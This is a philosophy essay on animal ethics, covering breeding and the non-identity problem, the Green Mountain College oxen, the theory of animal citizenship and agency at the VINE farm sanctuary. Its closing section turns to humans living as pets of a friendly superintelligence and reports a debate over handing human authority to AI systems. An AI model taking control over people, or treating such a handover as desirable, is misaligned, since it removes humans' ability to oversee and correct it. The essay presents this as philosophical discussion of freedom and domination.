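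Palmer used the non-identity problem against Thompson, who had written as if a hen bred blind were better off than she would otherwise have been. Palmer argued that this hen could never have been sighted, because a sighted hen hatched in her place would have been a different bird. Breeding her blind therefore neither benefits nor harms her. It is also hard to say that it violates her rights, since there was no hen to have rights before conception. If a farmer instead gave hens a drug that blinded the embryos they were already carrying, he would harm the chicks, though the flock might look exactly the same. Few people would think the timing matters that much.

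The argument covers only the act that brings Otto into existence, so he can still complain if the breeder later refuses to pay for an operation to open his airway. It also doesn't cover his mother, who was already alive. Evans and Adams (2010), in *Proportion of litters of purebred dogs born by caesarean section*, found that vets delivered more than 80% of bulldog and French bulldog litters surgically. Heikkinen argues similarly that people who buy milk encourage farmers to make existing cows pregnant again, so they cannot say that those cows owe their lives to the purchase. People who buy flat-faced puppies likewise encourage breeders to put a living dog through another pregnancy and perhaps another operation.

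The problem is a serious obstacle to Francione's argument about the last two dogs. Their puppies would have good homes and, we may suppose, healthy bodies, so he can't say that breeding makes them worse off. The conditional duty doesn't help him unless the dogs could produce puppies with better lives. He would need to show that being a pet is a harm in itself, however good the life, and a puppy's evident pleasure in its life counts against him unless there is some reason to distrust that pleasure.

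### Whether Ruby's liking for people is an adaptive preference

The clearest adaptive preferences, like that of the woman barred from school, form during a lifetime, as someone gets used to having few options. Marian Dawkins (1977) found something similar in *Do Hens Suffer in Battery Cages?* When she let hens choose between a cage and an outdoor run, hens that had lived in cages were slower to choose the run than hens that already knew it, but they came to prefer it. Their first choices reflected what they were used to, so someone who stopped the experiment early might have concluded that hens like cages.

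If confinement has produced a preference, that preference should weaken once the animal has had time to get used to something better, and relatives raised with more freedom should not share it. The animal may also show signs of the desire it has given up, such as pacing or pecking at nothing. If the preference is part of the animal's nature, it should appear in animals with very different upbringings and last when they have other options.

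In the follow-up study that Sandøe and colleagues describe, sighted adult hens spent 21.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 13.6% for hens that had gone blind after hatching and 8.2% for hens blind from hatching. Breeding had removed the sight that guides pecking but not the urge to peck, even in birds that had never seen the ground, so a blind hen may be quiet without being satisfied.

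By these tests, a dog's liking for people is mostly part of her nature. Many street dogs in Kolkata seek people out although they can walk away, and Trut's foxes inherited their friendliness even when another mother carried them. Upbringing matters too, since Freedman, King and Elliot (1961), in *Critical Period in the Social Development of Dogs*, found that puppies who met no people until they were 14 weeks old were afraid of them. So dogs seem to inherit a readiness to like people, which early company turns into affection. A breeder who handles a puppy gently isn't depriving her of a truer wish to avoid humans.

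People bred the readiness into dogs for their own benefit. That is a reason to check whether the preference is good for the animal, but it doesn't by itself show that the preference is bad. Evolution didn't select our basic likings for our happiness either. Ruby's fondness for people gives her play, warmth and company that she enjoys, whereas breeding a hen not to want a nest gives the hen nothing and only saves the farmer from providing one. Breeding a dog not to mind being alone all day would be much more like breeding that hen.

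We also can't infer from Ruby's liking for her family whether she likes the rest of her life. She may adore them but be merely used to the lead, the locked door and the short walk, as Dawkins's hens were used to their cages. Her family could find out by spending some weeks giving her longer walks, a choice of routes and other dogs to meet. Trying this once may not be enough, because an animal that has never had a choice may need time to learn to use it.

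## Two working oxen and the case for animal citizenship

Bill and Lou, twin oxen, worked as a team for ten years at Green Mountain College, a small environmental college in Vermont. In the summer of 2012 Lou injured a hind leg, and Bill refused to plough with a new partner. Farm animals seldom get to refuse work, and in October the college announced that it would have both oxen killed and serve them as hamburgers in its dining hall.

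*Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (Kymlicka and Donaldson, 2014) uses the case to defend the view they set out three years earlier in *Zoopolis*. They think the college owed the oxen more than good care and a quick death, but they don't think it should have left them alone.

### How the story ended

The oxen came to the college as malnourished youngsters from a dairy farm and by all accounts lived well there, as the anthropologist Barbara King relates in WVAS's *The Story Of Bill And Lou* (2012). According to NHPR's *Despite Protest, College Plans To Slaughter, Serve Farm's Beloved Oxen*, Lou hurt himself stepping in a gopher hole. VINE, a Vermont sanctuary for farm animals, offered both oxen a free home, and more than 30,000 people signed a petition to save them. The college turned down the offer. On 31 October its president said the oxen would stay in familiar surroundings until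 a slaughterhouse could take them.

No slaughterhouse would take the oxen. The college's provost blamed threats from animal rights activists, according to The New York Times' *A Casualty Amid Battle to Save College Oxen* (2012). Lou's leg got worse, and with icy weather coming, the college put him down on 11 November on its vets' advice. That morning Bill waited by the gate instead of going out to graze. Nobody ate Lou, because his medication had made the meat unfit, according to the Associated Press' *Vermont College's Ox Meat Will Not be Used for Food* (2012).

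Press Herald reported that the college still would not send Bill to a sanctuary, but that it said he would stay on the farm and receive care "consistent with appropriate livestock practices". An assistant farm manager told The New York Times that this left his future open. The college closed in 2019, according to VTDigger's *Whiskey mogul plans to donate Poultney college campus to a Christian group* (2026).

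### What the college and the abolitionists overlooked

The college gave an environmental reason for killing the oxen. They had done the work of a tractor without burning fuel, but in retirement they would keep eating and emitting greenhouse gases without working. The head of the farm programme told NHPR that the farm was "not a petting zoo". Vegetarian students had originally asked for livestock so that the college would face up to what eating meat involves. One student said that if she ate hamburger, she would choose this one, because the oxen had had a great life.

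Anyone who buys beef in a supermarket will find her point hard to answer. About 70% of the students ate meat, and most of the cattle they would otherwise have eaten had probably had much worse lives. But it doesn't follow that Bill, who was healthy, had to die. The environmental argument is also weak. A founder of VINE Sanctuary found it repugnant to save resources by killing the elderly and disabled, and the sanctuary proposed that people stop breeding farm animals instead of killing the ones already alive. King wanted Bill to live out his years at the college, but thought the protesters should have respected the college's efforts and targeted factory farms.

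Abolitionists agree that killing the oxen would violate their rights, but they think the wrong began ten years earlier, when the college first put the pair to work.

Kymlicka and Donaldson believe that Bill and Lou could have been members of the college community who worked for it on fair terms and then retired there, as a groundsman might. In their view, both sides missed this option. The college thought the oxen had to earn their keep, and the abolitionists thought they should never have worked at all.

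### From caste to citizenship

The argument for animal citizenship begins with rights that every sentient animal has. A dog and a wolf have the same moral status, so people may not kill either of them for human benefit. But people bred dogs to depend on humans and left them no life outside human society. Kymlicka and Donaldson conclude that domesticated animals already belong to that society, though only as a caste whose purpose is to serve us. Human rules govern every part of these animals' lives and ignore their interests.

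Kymlicka and Donaldson think the remedy for domesticated animals, as for freed slaves, is full membership in society, granted legally through citizenship. They add that domestication has made this workable. Fellow citizens have to trust one another, communicate and share a street safely. People couldn't do this with cobras or tigers, but domestication favoured animals that were capable of it. Bill and Lou could have crushed a student against a wall with one careless step back, yet students worked beside them every day.

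The comparison with slavery is limited because freed slaves knew what citizenship was and demanded it, whereas an ox doesn't know he lacks it. If citizenship is good for Bill, it must be because of how people would then treat him.

### Citizens, sovereigns and denizens

Only domesticated animals would be citizens. Wild animals that live apart from people would be sovereign, with a right to their territory and to run their own lives there. People could not build on that land and would have to limit the pollution that reaches it. Pigeons, squirrels, raccoons and other undomesticated animals that live in towns would be "denizens", residents who may stay but don't take part in the citizens' cooperative scheme. A city could not exterminate its squirrels but would not have to protect them from hawks. All three groups would have the basic rights not to be killed, imprisoned or experimented on.

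In *Political Animals*, a recent restatement of their view, Donaldson and Kymlicka sort animals by whether they share a territory with people and whether they also share a society with them. The lines between these groups are not always clear. In *Political Animals?*, a review of *Zoopolis*, Grandjean (2014) asks whether ants are wild animals or denizens and mentions a moose that falls into a swimming pool.

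The street dogs of Kolkata are a more important case. Donaldson and Kymlicka count some formerly domesticated animals, such as city pigeons, as denizens, because they now live independently among us. If the dogs are denizens too, the city owes them a place on the street, but if they are citizens, it also owes them medical care and may teach them not to chase cyclists. The reason for making Ruby a citizen is that people bred her kind to depend on them and left it nowhere else to go. That is largely true of street dogs as well, and many seek people out, so they have a good claim to citizenship even though nobody owns them.

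### How an animal could have a say

As Grandjean explains, *Zoopolis* divides citizenship into three parts. A citizen has a right to live in the country, the government must count her interests as part of the public good, and she can help shape the rules. An animal could plainly have the first two. For the third, Donaldson and Kymlicka rely on dependent agency, which means acting on one's own preferences with help from trusted others who interpret and support those preferences.

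The idea comes from work on disability. Suppose a woman with a severe cognitive disability has to move house and cannot discuss the options. People who know her well could take her to stay in two places and watch her face, gestures and sounds. If they choose the house where she was at ease, she has had a say in a decision she could not have made alone. Ruby could have a say in the design of a park in much the same way, if someone who knew her watched where she went and told the planners. *Zoopolis* also suggests a public authority to represent domesticated animals in local and national government.

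Two United Nations conventions, the Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) and the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), already give the people they cover rights to participation as well as to protection and provision. These people include babies and people who will never be able to follow a political debate. Kymlicka and Donaldson infer that we have already stopped making citizenship depend on the ability to reason about laws, so we can't exclude animals for lacking that ability.

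This undercuts the usual reason for excluding animals but does not show that they must be included. States signed the conventions because they already regarded these children and adults as their own people. Whether a cow also belongs depends on the argument about caste.

### Rights and duties at work

Citizenship would have entitled Lou, in his last year, to treatment and a pasture after he injured his leg on the job. Kymlicka and Donaldson would give working animals safe conditions, health care, disability benefits and retirement. They also defend a right to an individual identity, which includes the relationships an animal loses when it is repeatedly sold. Bill and Lou would therefore have had a claim against being separated.

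Rescue from fire and flood is another of these rights, and American law partly recognises it. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans, officials told residents to leave their pets behind, and many refused to go without them. Federal law now requires emergency services to be ready to rescue pets, but it doesn't cover animals on farms or in laboratories.

Animal citizens would also have a duty of civility to other citizens, so people could teach a dog not to bite or jump up at strangers. Healey and Pepper would let a guardian control a dog only for the dog's sake. Kymlicka and Donaldson also allow training for the sake of others, since children and wolves have to learn manners too, but they say the rules must help all members of the society to flourish. They think present rules fail this test, because people punish animals for the slightest inconvenience to humans while ignoring the enormous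 burdens humans place on animals.

The other duty is to contribute. Sheep could graze around solar panels, and dogs could look for sheep that had wandered into danger. Kymlicka and Donaldson add that keeping someone from all useful work can exclude them, as long-term unemployment does. A border collie with nothing to do in a flat might well be better off with sheep to herd.

But they say that animals should contribute only in line with their own interests and inclinations, which makes this an odd sort of duty. Bill doesn't need a duty to plough if he enjoys it, and if he dislikes it, either the duty lapses or someone forces him. It would be safer to call this an opportunity to work, because farmers could too easily use a "duty" to justify forcing animals to work.

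### Whether citizenship would become an excuse

Some defenders of animal rights fear that, because animals can't vote, organise or argue, people could enforce animals' duties strictly and find reasons to neglect their rights. Kymlicka and Donaldson take the danger seriously and cite Green Mountain College as an example. The college described the oxen as members of a community "of care and respect" and claimed to listen to their interests, then decided that moving to a sanctuary would be so stressful that the oxen would be better off dead.

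Kymlicka and Donaldson reply that citizenship has to start by asking what, if anything, the animals want to do with people, which the college never asked. Most scientists who study farm animals don't ask this either. They compare the stress hormones of pigs in pens and in stalls, for example, but assume that the pigs are there to be eaten. A society that took the question seriously would let animals try living with less human contact. Kymlicka and Donaldson expect that most horses would spend more time with other horses, while many dogs would want to do even more with people.

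This is a good account of how people should treat animal citizens, but it can't guarantee that they will. The college misused the language of community, and it could as easily have misused the language of rights or welfare. The fear of such misuse is a reason to let someone else overrule the college, whatever theory it claims to follow.

### Citizens who are not political agents

Grandjean's main objection is that animals are innocent. *Zoopolis* holds that cats have no right to food that involves killing other animals, because each citizen's liberty is limited by the liberty of others. But a cat that kills a blackbird has done nothing wrong, since it cannot understand the rule or answer for breaking it. Grandjean thinks that imposing duties animals could never honour does violence to them, and that citizenship without duties isn't citizenship.

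Ladwig (2015), in *Animal Rights*, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory that an individual has a right when some part of its wellbeing is important enough to put others under a duty. A cow has an interest in company, moving about and staying alive. She also has an interest in membership, because she benefits if one particular state is responsible for her. But she has no idea of a political community or of herself as an equal member of it, so taking part in politics can't matter to her as it matters to us. She may change a public space by walking through it, but she doesn't intend to change how the public uses it.

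Hooley (2018), in *Political Agency, Citizenship, and Non-human Animals*, accepts much of this but still thinks domesticated animals are citizens. He distinguishes citizenship as membership from citizenship as responsible political agency. Babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities are citizens by membership alone, and he finds no consistent way to include them all while excluding dogs. A dog's human guardians remain responsible for what she does. He cites a news report about a Labrador in Seattle who took the bus to the dog park by herself. She clearly knew where she wanted to go. A city could learn from her that dogs need a way to get to the park, without assuming she had an opinion about public transport.

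Hooley's version seems better than the original. It keeps nearly all the practical conclusions, including the duty to find out what animals want, and Grandjean's cat is no longer a problem, because someone other than the cat is responsible for the blackbird. It gives up the claim that animals help to make the rules. Donaldson and Kymlicka would regret that, but they say in *Zoopolis* that animals could be citizens in the other two senses even if they were not political agents. Hooley also mentions a possible alternative to citizenship, an improved form of wardship in which guardians take an animal's preferences seriously. In practice, that might be hard to distinguish from his own view.

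### Whether animals would be bad for democracy

In *Democracy, Despots and Wolves*, Planinc (2014) draws on Plato and Rousseau to argue that stretching our ideas of freedom and agency to fit animals may make democracies more prone to unbridled, tyrannical liberty. Plato imagined a city with too much freedom, where horses and donkeys strode down the street and bumped into anyone who didn't get out of their way.

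In *Unruly Beasts*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2014) answer that she is mistaken about both animals and citizens. Most civil behaviour comes from habit and feelings such as empathy, rather than from reflection. A commuter doesn't weigh the arguments against pushing people off the platform, because pushing them never occurs to him. Dogs in city parks likewise learn to leave joggers and picnics alone. People must still reflect on whether their habits are just, as they eventually did about slavery, but being a citizen doesn't require it.

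It is hard to see how counting Ruby's interests would make her neighbours less reasonable. But Kymlicka and Donaldson also blame abstract reasoning for what happened to the oxen, because the college let a formula about carbon emissions override its friendship with them. This criticism is a little unfair. Sympathy moved thousands of people to defend two oxen with names and big brown eyes, but it does much less for the cattle routinely killed for hamburgers. People need an argument to extend their sympathy to those cattle, as the title of Gentle World's *They're all Bill and Lou* implies.

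A more serious difficulty is equality. In *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, Bauböck accepts that animals can be members of a political community but doubts that they can be equal members. Democratic citizens are equals because they jointly make the laws that bind them. He can imagine people and animals doing something like this at a farm sanctuary, but the sanctuary would still be subject to national laws, which animals cannot help to write. He thinks that all human citizens, by contrast, can learn enough to take part.

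Some people never can, however, and nobody calls them lesser citizens for that reason. Their equality must consist in how much their interests count, and animals could be equal in that way too. But disabled people share their legal status with others who can vote, sue and protest, some of whom are disabled themselves. If politicians neglected every domesticated animal in the country, none of the animals could complain in words. Humans would also pay for the animals' health care, and *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy* argues that people would need to feel some solidarity with animals before they could accept such burdens as legitimate.

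### Universal rights or membership

Cochrane (2013), in *Cosmozoopolis*, agrees that governments should protect animals but doubts that membership matters much. He thinks an animal's rights depend mainly on its capacities and interests, and he argues that wild animals should have the supposed rights of citizens too. Roads and power stations affect wild animals, so lawmakers should consider these animals' interests, and representatives could speak for whales as well as for dogs. Ruby's right to live among people protects her interest in a safe home, and a fox who lives in a wood has the same interest. People should sometimes add a chemical to a waterhole if it would save wild animals from a slow and painful death. Cochrane even suggests that many domesticated animals have a weaker claim to public health spending than wild ones, because their owners ought to pay for their care.

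Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, reply that children don't lose their public health care just because their parents ought to look after them too. A full health service for wild animals would mean trapping them, controlling what they ate and forcing check-ups on them. Ruby already lives in a way that makes regular care possible, so treating her takes away much less of her freedom. Donaldson and Kymlicka also accept that people owe justice to outsiders, including compensation for harm, so the two sides are closer on many practical questions than they sound.

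The difference is clearer if we imagine a wild moose in the Vermont woods with the same injury as Lou. The two animals suffer equally, and on Cochrane's principles they have equally strong claims to relief if people can provide it. But Lou ploughed the college's fields for ten years, and it seems clear that the college owed him a retirement that it didn't owe the moose. That debt comes from his history with the college rather than from his capacities.

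Edmundson, in *Do Animals Need Citizenship?*, would say that we can recognise the debt without making Lou a citizen. People have duties to pets because they are members of the family, and to farm animals because they are often co-workers. If breeding animals to be dependent was unjust, people owe them a remedy directly. He also asks why a Boston terrier living in London should be entitled to citizenship when a cooperative, well-liked Bostonian who has lived there for years has no moral right to demand it. Donaldson and Kymlicka could answer that the Bostonian is already a citizen elsewhere, whereas no other country will take the terrier in.

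Edmundson is probably right that the duties don't depend on the word "citizen." But recognizing duties to Lou as a co-worker does little to determine who decides whether the college has met them, and the college evidently thought that ten good years were enough. Citizenship would at least make Lou's retirement a public matter that the college could not settle for itself. A trustee with the power to go to court could do the same, and Edmundson points out that the law doesn't normally reserve trustees for citizens. Under either arrangement, a good deal depends on whether the person speaking for the animal judges its interests correctly.

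### Whether anyone can check an interpreter

Bill's refusal is easy to misinterpret. Kymlicka and Donaldson think he meant that if Lou was retiring, he would retire too, so they could spend their days together in the back meadow. They add that by showing this Bill signed his own death warrant, although the college had said months before the lecture that it would keep him. But the assistant farm manager told The New York Times that Bill did work alone, though less efficiently. If so, he may not have objected to ploughing. He may have disliked the new ox or, after ten years beside Lou, not known how to pull with another.

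The college and the sanctuary also disagreed about what was good for him. The college thought a move would distress the oxen. Wylie, writing for the sanctuary, thought that if one of them died there, the other would have a herd to comfort him. She offered to tell a college meeting how cattle with injuries like Lou's tend to fare, but the moderator refused. In *College spurns sanctuary's offer to adopt oxen destined for slaughter*, published in The Commons, the sanctuary says the college ignored or rejected every request to talk. Both sides had something at stake, since the college wanted to defend its farm and the sanctuary wanted to end that kind of farming.

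Some interpretations are easy to check. Kymlicka and Donaldson cite experiments from Budapest in which people listened to recorded barks and could tell what sort of situation each came from, which the researchers knew because they had made the recordings. No one has a similar record of whether an ox likes his job, but someone could find out a good deal by giving him a choice. Bill's handlers could have left the gate to the meadow open on ploughing days and seen whether he came to the yoke. They could have tried him with a cart or a different partner, and asked an outsider to predict what he would do. As with the hens that had only known cages, the test would have to last long enough for him to get used to the alternatives.

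An interpreter should also have nothing to gain from the answer, and someone else should be able to overrule her. Even for children, these safeguards are often weak. Edmundson notes that the UN committee that oversees the convention on children's rights can only make recommendations, which governments may ignore. Animals would need stronger safeguards because, unlike children, they will never grow old enough to contradict the people who spoke for them.

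No test could have shown whether Lou would rather die than face another winter on a bad leg. The vets could judge how much pain he was in and whether he would recover, and that may have been enough. Bill was healthy, and the college could easily have tested the claim that he could not cope with a move by sending both oxen to the sanctuary for a few weeks and bringing them home if they didn't settle.

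## Farm sanctuaries that let animals shape their own lives

VINE (Veganism Is the Next Evolution), the sanctuary that offered Bill and Lou a home, lets its animals decide much of what happens in their day. The staff try to defer to the animals unless someone is likely to get hurt, so VINE is a good place to find out how far dependent agency works in practice. In *Farmed Animal Sanctuaries* (2015), Donaldson and Kymlicka described sanctuaries as one of the few places where people ask what relationships farm animals might want with us.

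Eight researchers spent four days at VINE in late April 2018. The sanctuary then had more than 600 animals of about 18 species on 100 acres of hills, along with three resident humans, other staff and volunteers. A herd of half-wild cows lived mostly apart from people in the upper pasture and forest, and many of the birds lived in a valley below. Cows, sheep, alpacas, turkeys and hens mixed freely in the Commons, which lay between these two areas.

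Blattner, Donaldson and Wilcox (2020) explain in *Animal Agency in Community* that they had questions but no hypotheses to test. They helped build fences and hand out food, took notes, photographs and videos, and asked the staff about the animals' histories. Four days is a very short time for this kind of study, and they were hardly neutral. Two of them had given money to VINE, and Donaldson had spent years defending the idea she was examining. Although their account is good evidence of what can happen at a sanctuary, it is weak evidence of how often it happens.

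### What the animals could choose

Many of the choices were about space. Two chickens recovered in the infirmary, refused to leave and settled there with three others. A group of ducks took over a rooster coop. One duck avoided the big pond but liked a children's paddling pool, so the staff let him use one. A gate separates the Commons from the upper pasture because a few of the cows up there are too big or boisterous to be safe in a crowd. Many of the others can go through by standing at the gate until someone opens it, which some do often and others never do.

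The animals also chose their company. A sheep called Shadow spent time with the alpacas instead of with the other sheep. The only pig, Valkyrie, slept beside an alpaca called Domino and let nobody else come as close. Two emus who found the Commons stressful got a territory of their own.

Animals could change some of the routines too. The staff used to catch birds in the open for their daily health check, but after seeing how the birds reacted, they began checking each bird as it left the coop in the morning. An elderly cow called Autumn disliked the crowd at breakfast, so she waited until the others had left the barn, then came in for grain a staff member had saved for her. Frail cows usually live in the Commons, where the ground is easier, but the staff let one join the upper herd because she kept showing that she wanted to.

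We can see that a cow wants the gate open without guessing what she thinks about politics. She can also come back if she dislikes what she finds, which makes her choice easier to interpret than Bill's refusal to plough. Animals at VINE are free to avoid people altogether. Domino and several cows and turkeys came up to inspect the researchers, but one group of geese scolded them, and Valkyrie ignored them or hid. Researchers on a short visit are bound to learn the least about the animals who avoid humans most.

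### Whether the animals had rules of their own

Blattner and colleagues thought they saw three social norms in the Commons. The animals tolerated other residents, took care not to hurt them and touched one another freely. Twice a week the staff handed out a truckload of unsold supermarket produce, and cows jostled for it while hens were under their feet. The cows stepped over the hens, and the horned cows did not use their horns to drive others away.

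This is impressive, but it may not be a norm. A cow might avoid treading on a hen because cows are careful where they put their feet. Better evidence would be newcomers who arrived clumsy and became careful after the residents objected, but four days is too short to observe that. New cows and sheep do seem to learn from the others not to run in the barn, but people also enforce this rule by calling out "no running". The researchers did watch some hens from a laboratory, who had only ever drunk from bottles, learn from the residents how to drink from a basin. That shows the hens could learn from one another, but not that they had rules.

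VINE rehabilitates roosters from cockfights, and it once had so many that, according to its co-founder pattrice jones, the place felt "like a prison yard". The staff report that after they took in 90 hens, the bullying subsided almost overnight. The hens preferred the less violent roosters, so fighting no longer brought status. Although people decided to bring in the hens, it was the hens' preferences that changed how the roosters behaved.

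However, leaving animals to sort things out among themselves doesn't make every animal freer. Domino's father seemed to disapprove of Domino's friendship with Valkyrie and separated them when he could. Deckha, in *The Politics of Everyday Lives*, asks for more attention to this kind of power, including parents' power over their young. She was contributing to a debate that the citizenship forum GLOBALCIT hosted about Donaldson and Kymlicka's new book.

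### Ponds, shelters and a right to leave

In *Animals and the Right to Politics* (2025), Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that animals have a right to take part in politics themselves, instead of only having people act on their behalf. They borrow a test from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought the first question of politics was whether a group can settle its disagreements peacefully.

Donaldson and Kymlicka give an example that resembles the story of the roosters. Tuberculosis killed the dominant males in a troop of olive baboons, and the survivors, led by the females, became more tolerant. Young males who joined from other troops picked up the new habits, which lasted after all the original survivors had died.

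Donaldson and Kymlicka recommend a face-to-face politics for people and domesticated animals, which they call the "agora" after the public squares of ancient Greece. In a sanctuary, people would provide varied land and buildings, introduce animals to one another carefully, record where the animals go and whom they spend time with, and change the place in response. If ducks keep crowding into a small pond, for example, people could treat this as a proposal for a bigger one. Other proposals might be for more shade, trees or things to climb.

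"Proposal" is a loose word for this, because the ducks want water but don't know that anyone is planning a pond. Donaldson answers in *Doing Politics with Animals*, an interview with Meijer, that political agency doesn't require an intention to change institutions. The baboons changed their society by acting on their preferences. Cochrane, in *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, doubts that an animal who goes along with a group's customs has accepted its authority in Williams's sense. He also thinks animal societies are too violent to pass the test as often as Donaldson and Kymlicka suppose. He may well be right, but people don't need to settle this before building the ducks a bigger pond.

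In *Scale Political* (2026), Donaldson and Kymlicka write that domesticated animals are members of our society "unless and until they choose to exit". Few could safely leave now. Little land is free of people, wild animals have a claim to what remains, and most domesticated animals have lost the traditions that would help them survive alone. Some of VINE's ducks and chickens already move back and forth between the sanctuary and the wild, but a Belgian Blue cow who can't give birth without a caesarean couldn't live that way even if there were good land outside.

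### What people still decide

Miriam Jones, another of VINE's founders, describes the animals only as "as free as possible". The limits she mentions include fences, enforced routines, forced sterilisation and force-feeding. Pattrice jones thinks the cows in the upper pasture would happily explore beyond the fence, and some pigeons and doves who can't live in the wild clearly dislike their aviaries. The fences are there partly because the authorities may impound, quarantine or kill an animal who strays.

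People also decide which animals come to live there. The roosters, for example, had no say when 90 hens arrived. Residents can show that they dislike a newcomer, though, and the staff will separate animals who don't get on.

Most male animals arrive partly or fully neutered. If an unneutered male keeps mounting others and endangers them, the staff may segregate or sterilise him as a last resort. They don't interfere with birds who hide their nests and can raise their young safely. Most of the other animals will never be parents at VINE, which may be a loss to them. Autumn, who had lost nine calves at a dairy farm, later adopted a calf called Gemini. She apparently wanted a calf to look after, whether or not it was her own.

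Blattner and colleagues don't discuss euthanasia, although with so many old and unhealthy animals, somebody must sometimes decide whether to euthanise one. This is the greatest power that carers have and, as with Lou, they can't tell from an animal's behaviour whether it would rather die.

### When an animal refuses

Pepper and Healey (2021) argue in *Interspecies Justice* that animals can't consent, because consenting means intentionally waiving a right and animals don't know they have rights. Animals can still assent by willingly going along with something, or dissent by struggling, hiding or refusing to move. Assent affects what people may do only if the animal understands what is on offer and is free to refuse. The assent must also be clearer when more is at stake. For example, a horse who stands still may be willing to be stroked, but that doesn't mean she has agreed to carry a rider.

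Pepper and Healey think people may not override an animal's refusal for the animal's own good when it is competent to decide for itself and has a strong enough interest in doing so. In their example, Dan invites a stray cat called Hubert indoors during a Canadian winter, but Hubert sometimes prefers to sit in the snow. Hubert knows the risks of life outside, so Dan must leave him there, even though he might get frostbite or be hit by a car. But if a deadly virus is spreading among the local cats, Dan may catch Hubert and have him vaccinated, because nobody can explain the virus to him.

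Even an animal who isn't competent to decide may get his way. Another cat, Sorensen, needs an operation for a minor complaint but is terrified of the vet. If the fear would be worse for him than the complaint, his owner should call off the operation.

The person who wants to override an animal's refusal also judges whether the animal is competent to decide, and people nearly always know something the animal doesn't. Hubert doesn't know how many cats die on his road. If any gap in his knowledge were enough to override him, his refusals would never count. It seems more reasonable to ask whether he has experienced the danger or can at least perceive it, which is true of cold and traffic but not of a virus.

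This test fits most of what the staff do at VINE. The frail cow who wanted to join the upper herd could feel for herself how rough the ground was. A rooster called Baldy tries hard to stay out of the coop at night, but he isn't wary enough of predators, so the staff shut him in. A cow called CoCo needed many penicillin injections for pneumonia, and he now lets two of the staff approach only if they show him their open hands. They were right to treat him, even though he trusts them less as a result.

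Castration is harder to justify in this way. The staff do it mainly to protect other animals, whereas Pepper and Healey assume that Hubert alone would suffer if he went without the vaccine. An animal's failure to understand an operation can't justify doing it for someone else's benefit. Castration is justified only if the other animals need protection and nothing milder will work. Keeping the animal apart is usually milder, and the staff can reverse it.

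### Whether a sanctuary ends domination

VINE reduces humans' domination of its cows but doesn't end it. The cows can influence the people who have power over them, but they can't control that power. A cow can stand at the gate until someone comes, but the gate opens only because the staff care about what she wants. The staff could lock it tomorrow, and the cows could do nothing if the money ran out or a new manager preferred orderly herds.

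The ducks who can leave when they like come closest to escaping it. A right to leave would protect other animals in the same way, because people who treated them badly would lose them. But this would work only if the animals had somewhere safe to go.

Blattner and colleagues argue that freedom also depends on how others respond to us. A hen alone in an enormous field may be free from domination, but she has nobody to build her a shelter. This is a good reason to prefer VINE to the field, though the staff's power is just as one-sided.

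An outside trustee who could go to court, as Edmundson's reply suggested for Lou, would help more. The staff would have to record each refusal they overrode and explain it to someone who could stop them. On the looser test Gheaus uses for small children, a well-supervised sanctuary might not dominate its animals, because the staff couldn't harm them with impunity. It would still dominate them on the stricter definition, because the animals wouldn't control the trustee either, but on that definition every parent also dominates their baby.

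The power that VINE's staff still have over the animals is also easier to defend than an owner's power over a pet. The staff didn't breed the animals to depend on them, and they use their power mostly for the animals' sake. Ruby's assent to a walk doesn't justify her family's power to decide whether she gets one.

### Beyond six hundred animals

VINE's methods require people who know the animals well. One carer, Kevin Cudabac, spends hours counting the cows because they have so much land to roam. Eccles and Chang warn in *The Inescapable Harms of Animal Agriculture* that avian influenza and other dangers connected with farming increasingly threaten sanctuaries too.

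Donaldson and Kymlicka imagine many small communities of people and animals rather than one enormous sanctuary. These communities would grow up in the gaps within existing states and gradually change those states. Bauböck's objection about equality would still apply. Although a cow at VINE can get a gate opened, the animals would have no say in the national laws that govern these communities, such as the law on straying cattle.

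In *Politics with Animals*, Cavalieri thinks the conditions for an agora don't yet exist. She points to a 26-storey building in China designed to slaughter a million pigs a year, where it makes little sense to speak of people and animals having a relationship. She would rather support animals who resist, for instance by protecting those who escape, and she values sanctuaries partly as a way of refusing to go along with the system. Bauböck replies that setting animals against humans is unlikely to win over a majority. But a sanctuary can oppose the system while caring for its residents, as VINE already does by campaigning for Vermont to give up dairy farming.

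Farmers raise billions of animals, so sanctuaries could take in only a tiny fraction of them unless people first stopped breeding animals for food. Even then, if all of VINE's residents could have young whenever they liked, there would soon be too many for anyone to know individually. A sanctuary can let its animals decide a great deal about how they live, but people have to control how many there are.

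This way of living would be easier to extend to pets, because a dog like Ruby already has several people who know her well. Without needing 100 acres, her family could let her choose the route of her walk, leave the garden door open and stop picking her up when she struggles.

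## Humans kept by a friendly superintelligence

The cows at VINE can get through the gate because the staff are willing to open it. Marvin Minsky thought people might one day depend on computers in much the same way. In 1970 he told Life magazine that once computers got control, we might never get it back and would survive "at their sufferance". He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," which Robert Sparrow quotes in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023).

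Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, welcomed the prospect of humans becoming pets in 2015. Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes him as saying that we want to be "the family pet" and to be "taken care of all the time". Elon Musk predicts that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", according to Madison Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*.

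In the same article, published by Axios in November 2026, Mills reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta opposed any "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted people to keep their agency over the future. Amanda Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes even if it takes over whole tasks such as driving. Axios stood by its report.

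Suppose the machine in charge really is friendly. A woman called Joan lives in a town it looks after. It has cured her arthritis and made the town safe and prosperous, and in twenty years it has never stopped her from doing anything she wanted, though it easily could. Her position is much like Ruby's, except that Ruby has been put on a lead.

### Open doors and doorkeepers

Sparrow's case that Joan lacks something important comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) compares three theories of freedom. On Thomas Hobbes's theory, people are unfree only when something prevents them from doing what they want. If the machine closed the only road out of town, Joan would still be free as long as she didn't want to leave, and a prisoner could become free by no longer wanting to leave prison.

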